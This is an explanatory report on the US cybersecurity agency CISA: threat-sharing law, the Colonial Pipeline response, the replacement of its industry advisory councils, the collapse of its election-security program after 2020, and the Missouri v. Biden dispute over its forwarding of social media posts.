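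The recovery in 2024 is also weaker than it looks. A single private security platform joined that March and supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the public collection and 83 percent of those in the federal one. Without it, the total for the year would have been at most about 2.3 million. The companies that still take part may value the service. Those that gave the inspector general feedback did, but they were only 10 of the 135 participants it approached.

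GAO was more favorable in July 2025, concluding that the 2015 law had "positively contributed" to sharing between the government and others. It noted that outsiders had no readily available way to share threat information before the law. It also noted that agencies share by email, in written reports and in person, so sharing as a whole may have held up better than the automated service. But GAO relied largely on whether agencies had written the required policies and built the required tools. Neither GAO nor the inspector general could say how many attacks the shared data had stopped.

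### Colonial Pipeline: whom the company called

Early on 7 May 2021, an employee of Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on a computer. Criminals had encrypted part of the company's business network. Colonial didn't know whether the attackers could also reach the systems that controlled the flow of fuel, so within about an hour it began shutting down the pipeline. The attackers had entered through an old remote-access account that needed only a password.

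Colonial called the FBI and hired Mandiant, a security company that helps victims of attacks, but it did not call CISA. Four days later Brandon Wales, the agency's acting director, told a Senate committee that the FBI had brought CISA in, and that he didn't think Colonial would have contacted it otherwise. CISA was still waiting for technical details of the attack, which it could request from Colonial but had no power to demand. It could also offer help and warn other companies, and on 11 May it published an advisory with the FBI about DarkSide, the ransomware group responsible.

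Colonial's choice was reasonable from its own point of view. Mandiant could help rebuild the network, and the FBI could pursue the criminals. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and in June the Justice Department announced that it had recovered most of the bitcoin. CISA had less to offer a victim that could afford private experts. Information about how the attackers had got in mattered more to other pipeline companies, but Colonial would gain nothing from protecting them.

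Voluntary cooperation had already failed before the attack. TSA, which oversees pipeline security, had been asking Colonial to undergo a voluntary review of its cyber defenses. The company put it off, and its chief executive, Joseph Blount, later told Congress that the pandemic and an office move had caused the delay. It's impossible to know whether the review would have found the old account. CISA's free scanning probably would not have, because a working login with a stolen password doesn't look like a software flaw from outside.

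TSA issued its first binding directive to major pipeline companies on 27 May, less than three weeks after the attack. It told them to do three things:

- report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours;
- name a cybersecurity coordinator whom officials could reach at any time;
- compare their defenses with TSA's existing guidelines and report the gaps within 30 days.

A second directive in July required specific protections against ransomware, a recovery plan and a review of each company's network design. CISA advised TSA on the technical measures. TSA could act this quickly because an existing law let it issue emergency security directives without the usual public consultation, a power CISA lacked.

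Pipeline companies complained that some of the July requirements suited office computers better than pipeline controls, which operators can't always patch or restart without stopping the flow. TSA rewrote the directive in July 2022 to set security outcomes and let companies choose how to achieve them, and it extended the reporting deadline to 24 hours. A longer consultation might have caught these problems, but it would have left the voluntary guidelines in place for longer. TSA's first directive required the prompt reporting that CISA had been unable to get from Colonial.

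### The law that protects companies when they share

A company that shares details of an attack might expose customers' data and be sued, and competitors that exchange information might be accused of colluding. The liability shield in the 2015 information-sharing law also covers antitrust claims and applies whether companies share with the government or with each other. The law also requires participants to remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat.

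The cyber information-sharing law expired as scheduled on 30 September 2025, as a government shutdown began. Congress revived it in November in the bill that reopened the government, and has since extended it for short periods through spending bills. Sources disagree on how many times it has lapsed. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports two lapses, while *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) refers to "a handful". The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. House lawmakers introduced a spending bill on 8 December that would extend the law to 19 March 2027.

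Few people in Washington seem to want the law to end. The Trump administration has repeatedly called for a multiyear renewal, and a House committee voted unanimously in 2025 to extend the law through 2035. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to add the same extension to the annual defense bill.

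The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He has refused to allow a long renewal without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the law with the agency that shares its initials, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A long extension may become easier after Paul loses the chair in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate.

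Uncertainty about the law's status seems to have done less harm than the law's supporters feared. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organizations from starting to share or doing more. His members joined because they wanted to exchange information, so they would probably be among the last to stop. A hospital or utility with a cautious legal department may need the law's protection more, and it is easy to overlook companies that never start sharing.

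### The end of the advisory council, and its replacement

The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) gave companies a second legal protection because its meetings were exempt from open-meeting rules. Each sector had a council of companies and a matching council of government agencies, and the two could meet at short notice. The councils' documents were still subject to freedom-of-information law, as a former CISA employee pointed out in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*.

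Congress had authorized DHS to create exempt committees such as CIPAC but had never written CIPAC itself into law. This allowed one secretary to create it in 2006 and another, Kristi Noem, to end it in March 2025. The law firm Hogan Lovells noted that her order also ended several other advisory bodies, including the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board.

Companies reacted quickly. The oil and gas industry stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings until DHS restored the legal protections, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute. Representatives of several industries said their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive issues with officials, the trade publication Smart Cities Dive reported. In May 2026, infrastructure companies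 launched their own coalition, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which aims to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis (Geller, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*, 2026).

DHS created the replacement, ANCHOR-CI, on 1 July 2026, nearly 16 months after it ended CIPAC. ANCHOR-CI keeps the sector councils and adds councils for regions, particular industries and problems that cross sectors, such as a flaw in software that both hospitals and pipelines use. It is also exempt from the open-meeting rules. Geller reported that CISA was still setting it up in September.

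Sources disagree about whether companies have regained all their old protections. FDD's brief concludes that ANCHOR-CI preserves them, while Smart Cities Dive reports that it lacks CIPAC's liability protections. They may be describing different protections. The exemption from open-meeting rules has clearly survived, but it doesn't stop a regulator or customer from taking action over a weakness that a company admits. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's information-sharing center, told Smart Cities Dive that the government still needed to address these "legal exposures". Companies that believe they are less protected than before will probably say less in meetings, whichever reading of the law is right.

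Companies also have less control over the new councils. Under CIPAC, industries chose their own representatives. CISA's director now makes the final decision on who joins and can remove members. The director could bring in companies that the old councils overlooked, or convene the right people quickly in a crisis. But the director is a political appointee, and companies may be less candid if they suspect that officials choose members for their loyalty. ANCHOR-CI will last for two years unless the secretary renews it.

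### How far voluntary cooperation can go

The best argument for voluntary cooperation is still that it encourages candor. Researchers who tip off CISA about a ransomware attack in progress are not required to do so, and an engineer who trusts a government official may mention a weakness that no reporting form would have asked about. When CIPAC ended, companies that had been talking to the government lost their protected setting and went quiet. Their response supports the argument, but it also shows how easily this kind of cooperation can be interrupted.

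Some binding rules can be issued quickly, which weakens the argument for voluntary cooperation on grounds of speed. CISA can issue a warning or call companies together within hours, while its incident-reporting rule has taken more than four years. But TSA's first pipeline directive took 20 days. Rules are slow when an agency has to consult widely or lacks a clear legal power, and not every rule has these problems.

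The best argument against relying on voluntary cooperation is that the weakest operators are the most likely to stay away. A company that doesn't know what equipment it has won't sign up for scanning, and one with no security staff may not read the warning that CISA sends. Others have the resources to take part but choose not to, as Colonial did when it postponed its review.

Rules wouldn't help all of these operators equally. Colonial had the money to secure its remote-access accounts, and a requirement would probably have made it do so sooner. A small water utility may have one part-time technician, and a fine would only leave it with less money for repairs. A free assessment followed by a visit from a CISA advisor could help it more than a directive, if it accepts the offer and CISA has an advisor to send.

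CISA is now concentrating on fewer companies. *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the agency had identified about 100 vital ones for targeted talks about improving their security. This is a sensible use of limited staff, since a failure at one of these companies could affect millions of people. But the companies can still decline CISA's advice, and few small utilities are likely to be on the list.

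## Why did protecting elections make the agency a political target?

Like most of CISA's programs, its election program offered free help to organizations the agency could not command. Officials of both parties came to value the program. The agency's political trouble began in November 2020, when President Trump blamed his defeat partly on rigged voting machines. CISA, which helped to secure those machines, publicly contradicted him.

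### The 2017 designation

On 6 January 2017, two weeks before President Obama left office, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson designated election systems as critical infrastructure. Russian hackers had probed state systems during the 2016 campaign and had broken into the voter registration database in Illinois. The designation covered voter databases, voting machines, polling places and the systems that count and report votes. State and local officials could now ask DHS for the kind of help it already offered to power companies and banks, as Norden (2026), in *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden*, told House Democrats. (Norden works at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law institute that has opposed many of the Trump administration's election policies.)

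Johnson's decision gave DHS no power over elections. Under the Constitution, states run federal elections, subject to laws Congress passes, and they leave most of the work to thousands of counties and towns. CISA has "no constitutional, legal, or regulatory authority" over how they do it, as the Office of Senator Warner (2026) wrote in a letter to DHS.

Many states were still suspicious. Georgia's Republican secretary of state, Brian Kemp, called the idea federal overreach. In February 2017 the National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members include most states' chief election officials, passed a resolution against it. They worried that DHS might begin by giving advice and later give orders. DHS then took until September to tell the election chiefs of 21 states that Russian hackers had targeted their systems. The delay annoyed them but also showed why they needed better communication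 with Washington. The Trump administration kept the designation.

The help itself won over most officials. From 2018 the government paid for the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), a membership body for election offices. The center gave its members software to detect attacks on their computers and block malicious websites, and it passed warnings between them. Before it existed, a county clerk who noticed a suspicious login had no easy way to learn whether clerks in other states had seen the same thing.

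CISA also scanned election offices' systems for flaws, tested their defenses by trying to break in, and ran exercises in which officials practiced handling problems on election day. Before the 2024 election, it added ten election security advisers, one for each of its regions. Kim Wyman, a former secretary of state of Washington who had advised CISA on elections, told Inside Cybersecurity that the advisers had made local officials more aware of the agency's services. In 2023 and 2024, CISA carried out more than 700 cybersecurity assessments and nearly 1,300 physical security assessments for election offices, according to a letter from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).

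The physical assessments mattered because threats against election workers had multiplied after 2020. On election day in 2024, two-thirds of Arizona's counties received bomb threats. Every county had worked with CISA on matters such as camera placement and emergency plans, and Adrian Fontes, the Democratic secretary of state, credited that work for the smooth response, according to Route Fifty's *Trump’s cuts to federal cybersecurity agency CISA leave election officials worried* (2025). That is one official's judgment, but it helps explain why the later cuts met so much resistance.

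### November 2020, by date

In October 2020 CISA opened a web page called Rumor Control, which paired rumors about voting with short explanations of how elections work. In one entry, the agency explained that election-night totals are unofficial and that later changes don't mean anyone has hacked the count. A few weeks later Trump's early leads in several states shrank as officials counted mail ballots, and he called the change fraud.

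Americans voted on 3 November, and news organizations called the race for Joe Biden on 7 November. Trump would not concede. CISA had designed Rumor Control mainly to counter foreign disinformation, but its entries now repeatedly contradicted the president's allies. One entry rejected a story that an intelligence agency's supercomputer had switched votes. White House officials asked CISA to edit or remove some of the material, Reuters reported at the time, and CISA refused to delete accurate information.

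On 12 November two councils that grew out of the 2017 designation said in a joint statement that the election was "the most secure in American history" and that they had no evidence that any voting system had lost, deleted or changed votes. The councils' members included CISA, the federal Election Assistance Commission, state and local election officials, and makers of voting equipment. News reports, including one in SecurityWeek, often attribute the quoted phrase to Christopher Krebs, CISA's director. He did not sign the statement, but one of his assistant directors did, and CISA published it.

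On 17 November Krebs posted a message on Twitter citing 59 election security experts who had found no credible evidence of computer fraud in the result. Trump, who had appointed him, dismissed him on Twitter that evening. Trump called the statement on the election's security "highly inaccurate". He said dead people had voted, officials had kept poll watchers out, votes had arrived late, and "glitches" in voting machines had switched votes to Biden. Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs* reproduces part of the message.

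Trump's attorney general, William Barr, still wanted the agency's opinion. In December he questioned about ten specialists from CISA and the FBI on whether anyone could have hacked the vote, according to ProPublica. He had already said publicly that the Justice Department had found no evidence of widespread fraud.

### Why a technical assurance became a political act

CISA was qualified to judge only one of Trump's four complaints, that machines had switched votes. It keeps no list of dead voters and has no say over where poll watchers stand. Whether a machine switched votes is a technical question, and officials can usually settle it by comparing the machine's count with the paper ballots. Georgia did this by hand for about five million ballots that November. Counters found several thousand ballots that counties had missed through human error, and they confirmed that Biden had won.

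Most people who heard that the 2020 election was "secure" probably took it to mean that the right candidate had won. The difference between those two claims hardly matters in an ordinary year. Federal officials gave a similar assurance about the 2018 midterms, and it caused no crisis because nobody with power over CISA disputed the outcome. In 2020, President Trump disputed the outcome. He could dismiss CISA's director at will, and any honest answer about the voting machines undercut his claim to have won.

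CISA could not have stayed neutral by saying nothing, either. It had spent three years encouraging state officials to rely on it, and those officials were now facing accusations and threats over voting machines CISA had helped them protect. If the agency had gone quiet just as the president attacked the machines, voters could reasonably have concluded that it doubted them too.

Critics have a fair point about the wording of the claim that the 2020 election was "the most secure in American history." There was no agreed measure behind it, and the councils made it while states were still checking their counts. The best support for it was that about 95 percent of votes in 2020 had a paper record, by Krebs's figures, up from 82 percent in 2016. The narrower sentence about machines would have been enough and much easier to defend. It probably wouldn't have saved Krebs's job, because it contradicted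 Trump just as directly.

### The memorandum against Krebs

Trump returned to the matter early in his second term, in a memorandum of 9 April 2025 titled *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*. He accused Krebs of having "falsely and baselessly denied that the 2020 election was rigged and stolen", and CISA of suppressing conservative views through its contacts with social media companies.

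Trump told agencies to revoke Krebs's security clearance. He also suspended, pending review, the clearances of people at organizations associated with Krebs, including his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne (The Record, *Trump orders probe of former CISA Director Chris Krebs over alleged censorship*, 2025). The Justice Department and DHS were to investigate Krebs's time in government and CISA's conduct over the previous six years.

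A week later Krebs resigned from SentinelOne to contest the investigation. "This is my fight, not the company's," he told colleagues, according to The Record's *Chris Krebs leaves SentinelOne after Trump memo, saying ‘this is my fight’*. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) recounted the dispute a year afterwards and mentioned the order to investigate, but no charges or findings.

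The memorandum also affected people it didn't name. Votebeat (2025) reported that election officials, many of whom had vouched for the 2020 result themselves, worried that they might face retribution next. In July 2025 two senior Democrats on the congressional committees that oversee elections, Morelle and Padilla (2025), wrote that they had heard complaints that CISA's staff were afraid to work with election officials, though they added the caveat "if accurate".

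### How the administration closed the program

By then CISA had stopped most of its election work. In February 2025 it placed on leave 17 employees who worked with election officials, including the ten regional advisers. In mid-February Bridget Bean, the acting director, ordered a pause in all election security activities while the agency reviewed them. CISA said it had finished the review in March. It has not published the results and, according to Warner's letter, has indicated that it does not plan to.

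The secretaries of state had written to Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, asking her to preserve the core services. She replied in March that they would remain available. In November, Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, said the secretaries were still waiting to hear the agency's plans, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025).

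In March 2025 CISA also ended its funding for the EI-ISAC, and it later abolished the regional adviser posts. People who work with election officials told KQ2 that the agency still provided some services after the specialists had gone.

The administration then tried to make the closure permanent. In its fiscal 2026 budget it proposed abolishing the whole election security program, cutting 14 posts and about $39.6 million, Defense One (2025) reported. It proposed the same for fiscal 2027. In the 2026 spending law, enacted in April, Congress instead gave CISA $39.61 million to continue the program and told it to restore an adviser in every region and keep the EI-ISAC going.

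Four months later CISA had given the EI-ISAC none of this money and was only beginning to rehire staff, according to a September letter from the Office of Senator Padilla (2026). Congress had put its instructions in a statement accompanying the law. Agencies usually follow such statements but normally aren't bound by them as they are by the text of a law.

A few months into Trump's second term, political appointees at DHS also asked CISA to secretly acquire a voting machine, hack it and report the results for the White House, according to *Officials fear cybersecurity agency meant to protect US elections compromised by Trump* (2026), a ProPublica investigation republished by Raw Story. They told CISA not to alert the manufacturer if it found flaws, as it normally would. One of the two former officials who described the request feared that the White House might save the findings and use them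 to reject an election result it disliked.

CISA's staff replied that they couldn't do it, partly because the administration had just laid off the people with the necessary skills. The appointees eventually gave up. The account comes from two unnamed people, but if it is right, more money for CISA would not remove the danger it describes. Election officials had confidentially shown the agency their weaknesses so that it could help fix them.

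### The argument over whose job this is

The administration mainly argues that CISA had strayed from its purpose. At her confirmation hearing in January 2025, Noem said the agency had gone "far off mission". She later told Congress that its election program had infringed the First Amendment rights of Trump's supporters, according to MeriTalk. In its fiscal 2027 budget documents, the administration said that without the program, CISA would concentrate on its "core mission areas".

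This argument may justify ending CISA's work on false information, but it doesn't explain why the agency also stopped testing whether hackers could get into a county's voter database. Election systems are still on the government's list of critical infrastructure, and CISA is still the agency responsible for them, so it is hard to call protecting them a distraction from its mission.

Another argument is that elections belong to the states, which should therefore pay to protect them. This fits the administration's wider policy. In a March 2025 executive order, Trump declared that state and local governments, and even individuals, should take the lead in preparing for cyberattacks and other disasters. The Constitution also supports the argument, and the states made much the same point when they opposed the designation in 2017. Kris Warner, West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, came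 close to this view when he told the Associated Press that he regards CISA "as a resource and not as a service provider".

Election officials reply that CISA never ran elections. They say it helped only when asked, and they could ignore its advice. They also say that states can't replace all of its help, because counties don't gather intelligence in Russia or Iran, and one state can't see attacks on the others. Jocelyn Benson, Michigan's Democratic secretary of state, said that the states had to rebuild their own networks but could "never replicate" what the federal government had built, according to Parks (2026), in *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections*.

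The administration's other actions further weaken its case that its main concern is leaving elections to the states. It has sued states for private voter registration data and has obtained voting machines and ballots in some places, Parks reported, and Trump has talked of wanting to "take over" elections. These actions have also made officials reluctant to accept the federal help that remains.

### The 2026 midterms and what states used instead

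That reluctance was visible well before the midterms. In June 2025 hackers broke into an Arizona website for political candidates and replaced the candidates' photographs with pictures of Iran's former supreme leader Ruhollah Khomeini. Norden reported that Fontes delayed telling CISA because his office no longer trusted the agency to cooperate in good faith. Matt Crane, a former Republican county clerk who leads Colorado's association of local election officials, told Parks that he was "actively discouraging" counties from working with DHS.

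Markwayne Mullin, who replaced Noem as secretary in 2026, did not reassure them. As a member of Congress, he had voted against certifying the 2020 result. Heather Honey, the department's lead official on elections, had a long record of spreading false claims about elections. CISA said it still offered free services on request, but it would not tell Parks how many election offices had received any during Trump's second term. Paul Lux, a Republican election supervisor in Florida, knew of no county in his state that had received help recently.

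CISA tried to return late in the campaign. In August its acting director, Nick Andersen, joined a call with secretaries of state from both parties, and the agency promised physical and cybersecurity assessments on request, according to PBS's *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away*. Fontes said he told the federal officials he didn't trust them, and that they acknowledged it was too late to do anything for 2026.

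On 24 September, 40 days before the vote and more than a month after Mullin's own deadline, DHS published a 13-page election security plan. The plan listed threats such as software flaws, hacked voter databases and bomb hoaxes, and in it DHS said CISA had "consistently" received support to help election officials. Swenson (2026) reported in *US cybersecurity agency releases election infrastructure plan 40 days before midterms* that many of those officials disagreed, saying live exercises and break-in tests had not been available that year.

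The officials' experiences differed. According to ABC News' *40 days to midterms* (2026), Warner said that CISA had reviewed West Virginia's public websites throughout Trump's second term. But his office had also hired one of CISA's departing election advisers, which very few states could do. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* that Arizona still planned to accept federal help on election day, despite Fontes's complaints.

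In 2024 CISA ran an election war room, exchanged intelligence with states and briefed reporters every few hours. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times article, published on the eve of the 2026 vote, which reported that the agency would be "largely absent" this time. The EI-ISAC planned its own virtual room, where officials could compare threats during the day, and did not invite DHS.

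Election day, 3 November, brought few serious threats. A bomb threat briefly forced voters out of a polling place in Ohio, and faulty equipment in New York and Florida set off unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*. But one quiet election day is weak evidence that states can manage without CISA, because a state with weak defenses can get through such a day as easily as a well-defended one.

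States and counties had replaced some of the lost services. These were the main substitutes:

- **Private companies.** Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on firms that would test its systems by trying to break in.
- **Paid memberships.** At least 13 states had bought statewide access to the MS-ISAC, the EI-ISAC's sister center for all state and local governments, which had also lost its federal funding.
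- **State agencies.** Georgia's emergency management agency scans election offices' systems, and Montana, New Jersey and Pennsylvania have working groups that coordinate help from several agencies.
- **Former CISA staff.** Some of the agency's election experts helped to start the Election Security Exchange, which publishes threat analysis and advice that any election office can use.

Large or well-funded offices could put together a reasonable package from these, but small ones had more trouble. By June 2026 the EI-ISAC, which now charges for membership, had less than 20 percent of its former members. Some counties could have joined free because their state had already paid, but the center struggled to notify them all. In a Brennan Center survey of local election officials published that April, 75 percent said their state or local government had provided no extra resources to make up for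 the federal cuts. Only 6 percent said the state and local response had fully replaced what they had lost.

Intelligence about foreign hackers was the hardest thing to replace, because states can't buy it from a contractor. Shenna Bellows, Maine's Democratic secretary of state, wanted the federal briefings back, although she said the cuts had broken officials' trust. The September plan described no specific threat to the 2026 vote from Russia, China or Iran. Lux expects election officials to let the federal government return if it wants to, but to keep their distance from it.

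## Did CISA censor Americans?

CISA passed complaints about social media posts to the companies that hosted them, and the companies removed or labeled some of the posts. Critics call this censorship by proxy. CISA did most of this in 2018 and 2020, while Donald Trump was president. Nobody has produced evidence that CISA threatened a company for refusing. The Supreme Court declined in 2024 to decide whether the practice violated the First Amendment anyway, and a settlement in 2026 left the question open.

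### From foreign propaganda to domestic rumors

CISA's work on false information began as a response to Russian operatives who had posed as Americans online during the 2016 campaign to inflame political arguments. In 2018 DHS set up a Countering Foreign Influence Task Force in the directorate that became CISA that November. The task force put election officials in touch with social media companies and taught the public how foreign campaigns work. One of its leaflets used a made-up quarrel over pineapple on pizza to show how foreign agents pick a divisive topic and stir up both sides.

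In early 2021 CISA turned the task force into a team on "mis-, dis- and malinformation". Misinformation is false, though the person spreading it may believe it. Disinformation is a deliberate falsehood. Malinformation is based on fact but used out of context to mislead or do harm.

These definitions apply to Americans as well as foreigners, and the last one covers true statements. CISA could tell a voter which day the polls opened, but it had no special skill in judging whether someone had used a true fact misleadingly. Jen Easterly, who became director in July 2021, added to the unease that November when she said the most critical infrastructure was "our cognitive infrastructure".

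CISA reduced its work on domestic posts after 2022, and the second Trump administration put the staff still doing that work on leave in February 2025. The agency's Rumor Control page raised a different issue, because CISA used it to publish its own corrections and did not ask anyone to take anything down.

### How switchboarding worked

CISA's staff used the word "switchboarding" for passing election officials' reports of false posts to social media companies. They did it for the 2018 midterms and again, on a larger scale, in 2020. A report typically traveled like this:

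1. A state or county official noticed a post that seemed false, such as one giving the wrong election date.
2. The official emailed it to CISA or to the EI-ISAC, the CISA-funded center for election offices.
3. CISA forwarded the email to the platform with a disclaimer.
4. The platform checked the post against its own rules and decided whether to remove it, label it or leave it alone.

In the disclaimer, CISA said it was not the source of the information and was forwarding it unedited. It said it did not have or seek the ability to remove posts, and that it would not reward or punish a company for its response to any follow-up questions. It also said it might share the information with law enforcement or intelligence agencies.

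Besides forwarding messages, CISA sometimes asked an election office whether a claim was true and gave the platform the answer. Brian Scully, who led the team, testified in the later lawsuit that he understood a report would prompt the platform to consider moderating the post. The reports varied in seriousness. Some concerned fake election websites set up to steal voters' personal details, but one batch from Colorado included a small Twitter account that described itself as a parody.

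CISA did not switchboard for the 2022 midterms. Scully said the agency decided this in late April or early May 2022 because the work took too much staff time. Missouri and Louisiana sued on 5 May. In a letter to the secretary of homeland security, the House Judiciary Committee (2023) wrote that Kim Wyman, CISA's former election adviser, had admitted that the agency moved the work to a body it funded in order to evade the lawsuit.

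The dates fit either explanation. But the EI-ISAC had already been sending officials' reports to platforms in 2020, so CISA did not have to create a new channel to hide its involvement. The committee still has a point about money, because if it was unconstitutional for CISA to forward these reports, paying someone else to do it would not obviously have solved the problem.

### The Election Integrity Partnership

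Much of the controversy concerns a private project that CISA encouraged but did not run. In the summer of 2020, four Stanford students working as interns at CISA noticed that local election officials had nobody to help them assess false stories about voting. Their idea for filling this gap became the Election Integrity Partnership, a coalition of research groups at Stanford and the University of Washington, the analytics company Graphika, and a laboratory at the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, D.C. The organizers consulted CISA and presented their plan to the agency on 9 July, according to the partnership's *The Long Fuse* (2021). The partners said their funding came mainly from foundations, though federal science grants supported some of the researchers.

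Analysts opened a "ticket" for each false or misleading story they found. If a post seemed to break a platform's published rules, they added the company to the ticket so its staff could review the post. Reports that election officials sent to the EI-ISAC also went into the ticket system, so the same complaint could reach a platform through both CISA and the Partnership. The EI-ISAC's parent organization filed 16 percent of the tickets, and the Partnership's own members filed 79 percent.

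Between September and November 2020 the Partnership handled 639 tickets containing 4,832 web addresses. (RealClearInvestigations (2023), which is critical of the project, counts 4,784.) In December the researchers checked what had happened to the posts they had reported:

| Visible result | Share of reported addresses |
|---|---|
| No action | 65% |
| Warning label added | 21% |
| Removed | 13% |
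| Hidden behind a warning | 1% |

These figures may overstate or understate the platforms' response. Users may have deleted some of the "removed" posts themselves, and the researchers couldn't detect whether a platform had quietly shown a post to fewer people. The figures also don't show how many posts the platforms would have acted on anyway.

Critics sometimes cite larger numbers. The big platforms "responded" to at least 75 percent of the tickets they were asked to look at, meaning only that they confirmed they were investigating. The 22 million figure is roughly the number of tweets the researchers later collected to study how the false stories had spread, not the number they reported to anyone.

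The burden fell mostly on the right. According to the Election Integrity Partnership, the main repeat spreaders of false stories included Trump, his family and conservative media figures. This probably reflects who was disputing the election more than the researchers' politics, since 72 percent of the tickets concerned attempts to discredit the result. But the researchers chose which states and groups to watch most closely, and they found an outside fact-check for only 42 percent of the tickets. The rest included claims that were hard to disprove, which are a weaker basis for asking a company to act.

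Less than 1 percent of the tickets had a foreign element. The researchers wrote that no federal agency had authority over election misinformation from Americans, which left "a critical gap for non-governmental entities to fill". Critics read this as an admission that officials had private researchers do what the government could not. The researchers presented the gap as a reason for private groups to step in, which they are free to do.

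Private groups may report any post they like, provided they aren't acting as the government's agents. CISA helped the Election Integrity Partnership get started and shared some of its channels, but there is no good evidence that CISA chose which posts the Partnership reported. The Partnership worked in a smaller form in 2022 and did not return for the 2024 election.

### What the critics allege

In June 2023 the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee published a staff report called *The Weaponization of CISA*. They called the agency "the nerve center" of federal "surveillance and censorship operations on social media", as quoted by AMAC, a conservative membership group for older Americans. They accused CISA of using technology companies and government-funded groups to censor people on its behalf, and of trying to hide it. The Washington Times (2023) highlighted their finding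 that CISA had shifted its focus from foreign disinformation to Americans' posts.

The shift to domestic speech is well documented. The word "surveillance" is harder to justify because, by the report's own account, switchboarding started with election officials sending posts to CISA.

The lawsuit, Missouri v. Biden, was broader. The two states' Republican attorneys general filed it, and five social media users joined them: three doctors who had criticized Covid policy, health activist Jill Hines, and Jim Hoft, who runs the conservative news site The Gateway Pundit. The plaintiffs alleged that federal officials had "pressured, coerced, induced, and encouraged" platforms to suppress posts about Covid, the 2020 election and a news story about Hunter Biden's laptop, according to the *Consent Decree*, the 2026 agreement that ended the case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of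 Louisiana.

The plaintiffs treated these contacts as one campaign. White House officials had publicly criticized the platforms and talked about changing the law that shields them from lawsuits over users' posts. The plaintiffs argued that a company that feared the White House would also hesitate to refuse a polite request from CISA.

People often confuse CISA's program with the Disinformation Governance Board, which DHS announced on 27 April 2022, eight days before the states sued. The board belonged to DHS headquarters, not to CISA. DHS said the board would coordinate the department's disinformation policies, but critics called it a "Ministry of Truth". DHS suspended it within three weeks and abolished it that August. The board never took over CISA's switchboarding and had no power to remove posts.

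### The defense

CISA's defenders point out that the agency had no power to fine a platform, revoke its license or order it to delete anything. They add that the platforms had their own rules against election falsehoods and often left reported posts alone. Platforms took no action on 65 percent of the posts the Partnership reported, even though its analysts had picked out posts they thought broke those rules. But there is no equally complete count for the posts CISA forwarded.

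The defenders also point out that the complaints came from state and local officials, including Republicans. This explains why CISA saw switchboarding as a service to election offices. It doesn't settle the constitutional question, because the First Amendment binds state and local officials too, and a county clerk's request to remove a critic's post probably gets more attention when CISA forwards it.

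The defense is most convincing for posts that could make someone lose their vote. If a post tells people to vote on Wednesday when the election is on Tuesday, an election office needs to reach the platform quickly. The defense is weaker for disputed claims about fraud, where the post may be part of a political argument and officials have a stake in how the dispute is resolved.

### Where persuasion becomes coercion

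American officials may criticize speech and ask private companies not to carry it, but they may not use threats to make the companies suppress it. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), the Supreme Court ruled that a Rhode Island commission had used threats to censor books. The commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable. It could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and a police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what they had done.

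When the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit heard Missouri v. Biden, it used four questions to decide whether a request was really a threat:

- What words and tone did the official use?
- Did the company understand the message as a threat?
- Did the official have authority over the company?
- Did the official mention bad consequences for refusing?

The Fifth Circuit recognized a second way to break the rule, which it called "significant encouragement". Officials can break the rule this way without threatening anyone, if they become so involved in a company's decisions that the decisions are no longer really its own. This test is much harder to apply, since a company may follow official advice simply because it finds the advice useful.

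### Missouri v. Biden in the courts

On 4 July 2023 Judge Terry Doughty, a Trump appointee in Louisiana, barred CISA and many other agencies from urging platforms to suppress protected speech. He wrote that, if the allegations were true, the case arguably involved the most massive attack on free speech in American history. His order still let officials alert platforms to posts meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Some of CISA's switchboarding fell into that category.

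The Fifth Circuit narrowed the order on 8 September and removed CISA from it. The judges found no "plain evidence that content was actually moderated per CISA's requests", and no sign that CISA had threatened anyone.

Less than four weeks later, on 3 October, the Fifth Circuit reversed itself and added CISA to the injunction in a revised opinion, *State of Missouri v. Biden* (2023). The plaintiffs had asked for a rehearing, and the court had first granted one by mistake and then withdrawn the order, as Talking Points Memo reported in *After Clerical Error, 5th Circuit Still Gives Red States Bonus Win* (2023).

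The judges now said that CISA had been the "primary facilitator" of the FBI's contacts with platforms and had worked with the FBI to push them to restrict hacked and leaked material. They said CISA had also told the platforms whether reported claims were true, so the platforms had relied on its judgment as well as their own. Techdirt's *5th Circuit Continues To 5th Circuit* (2023) compared the two opinions and found them almost identical apart from the new passage on CISA.

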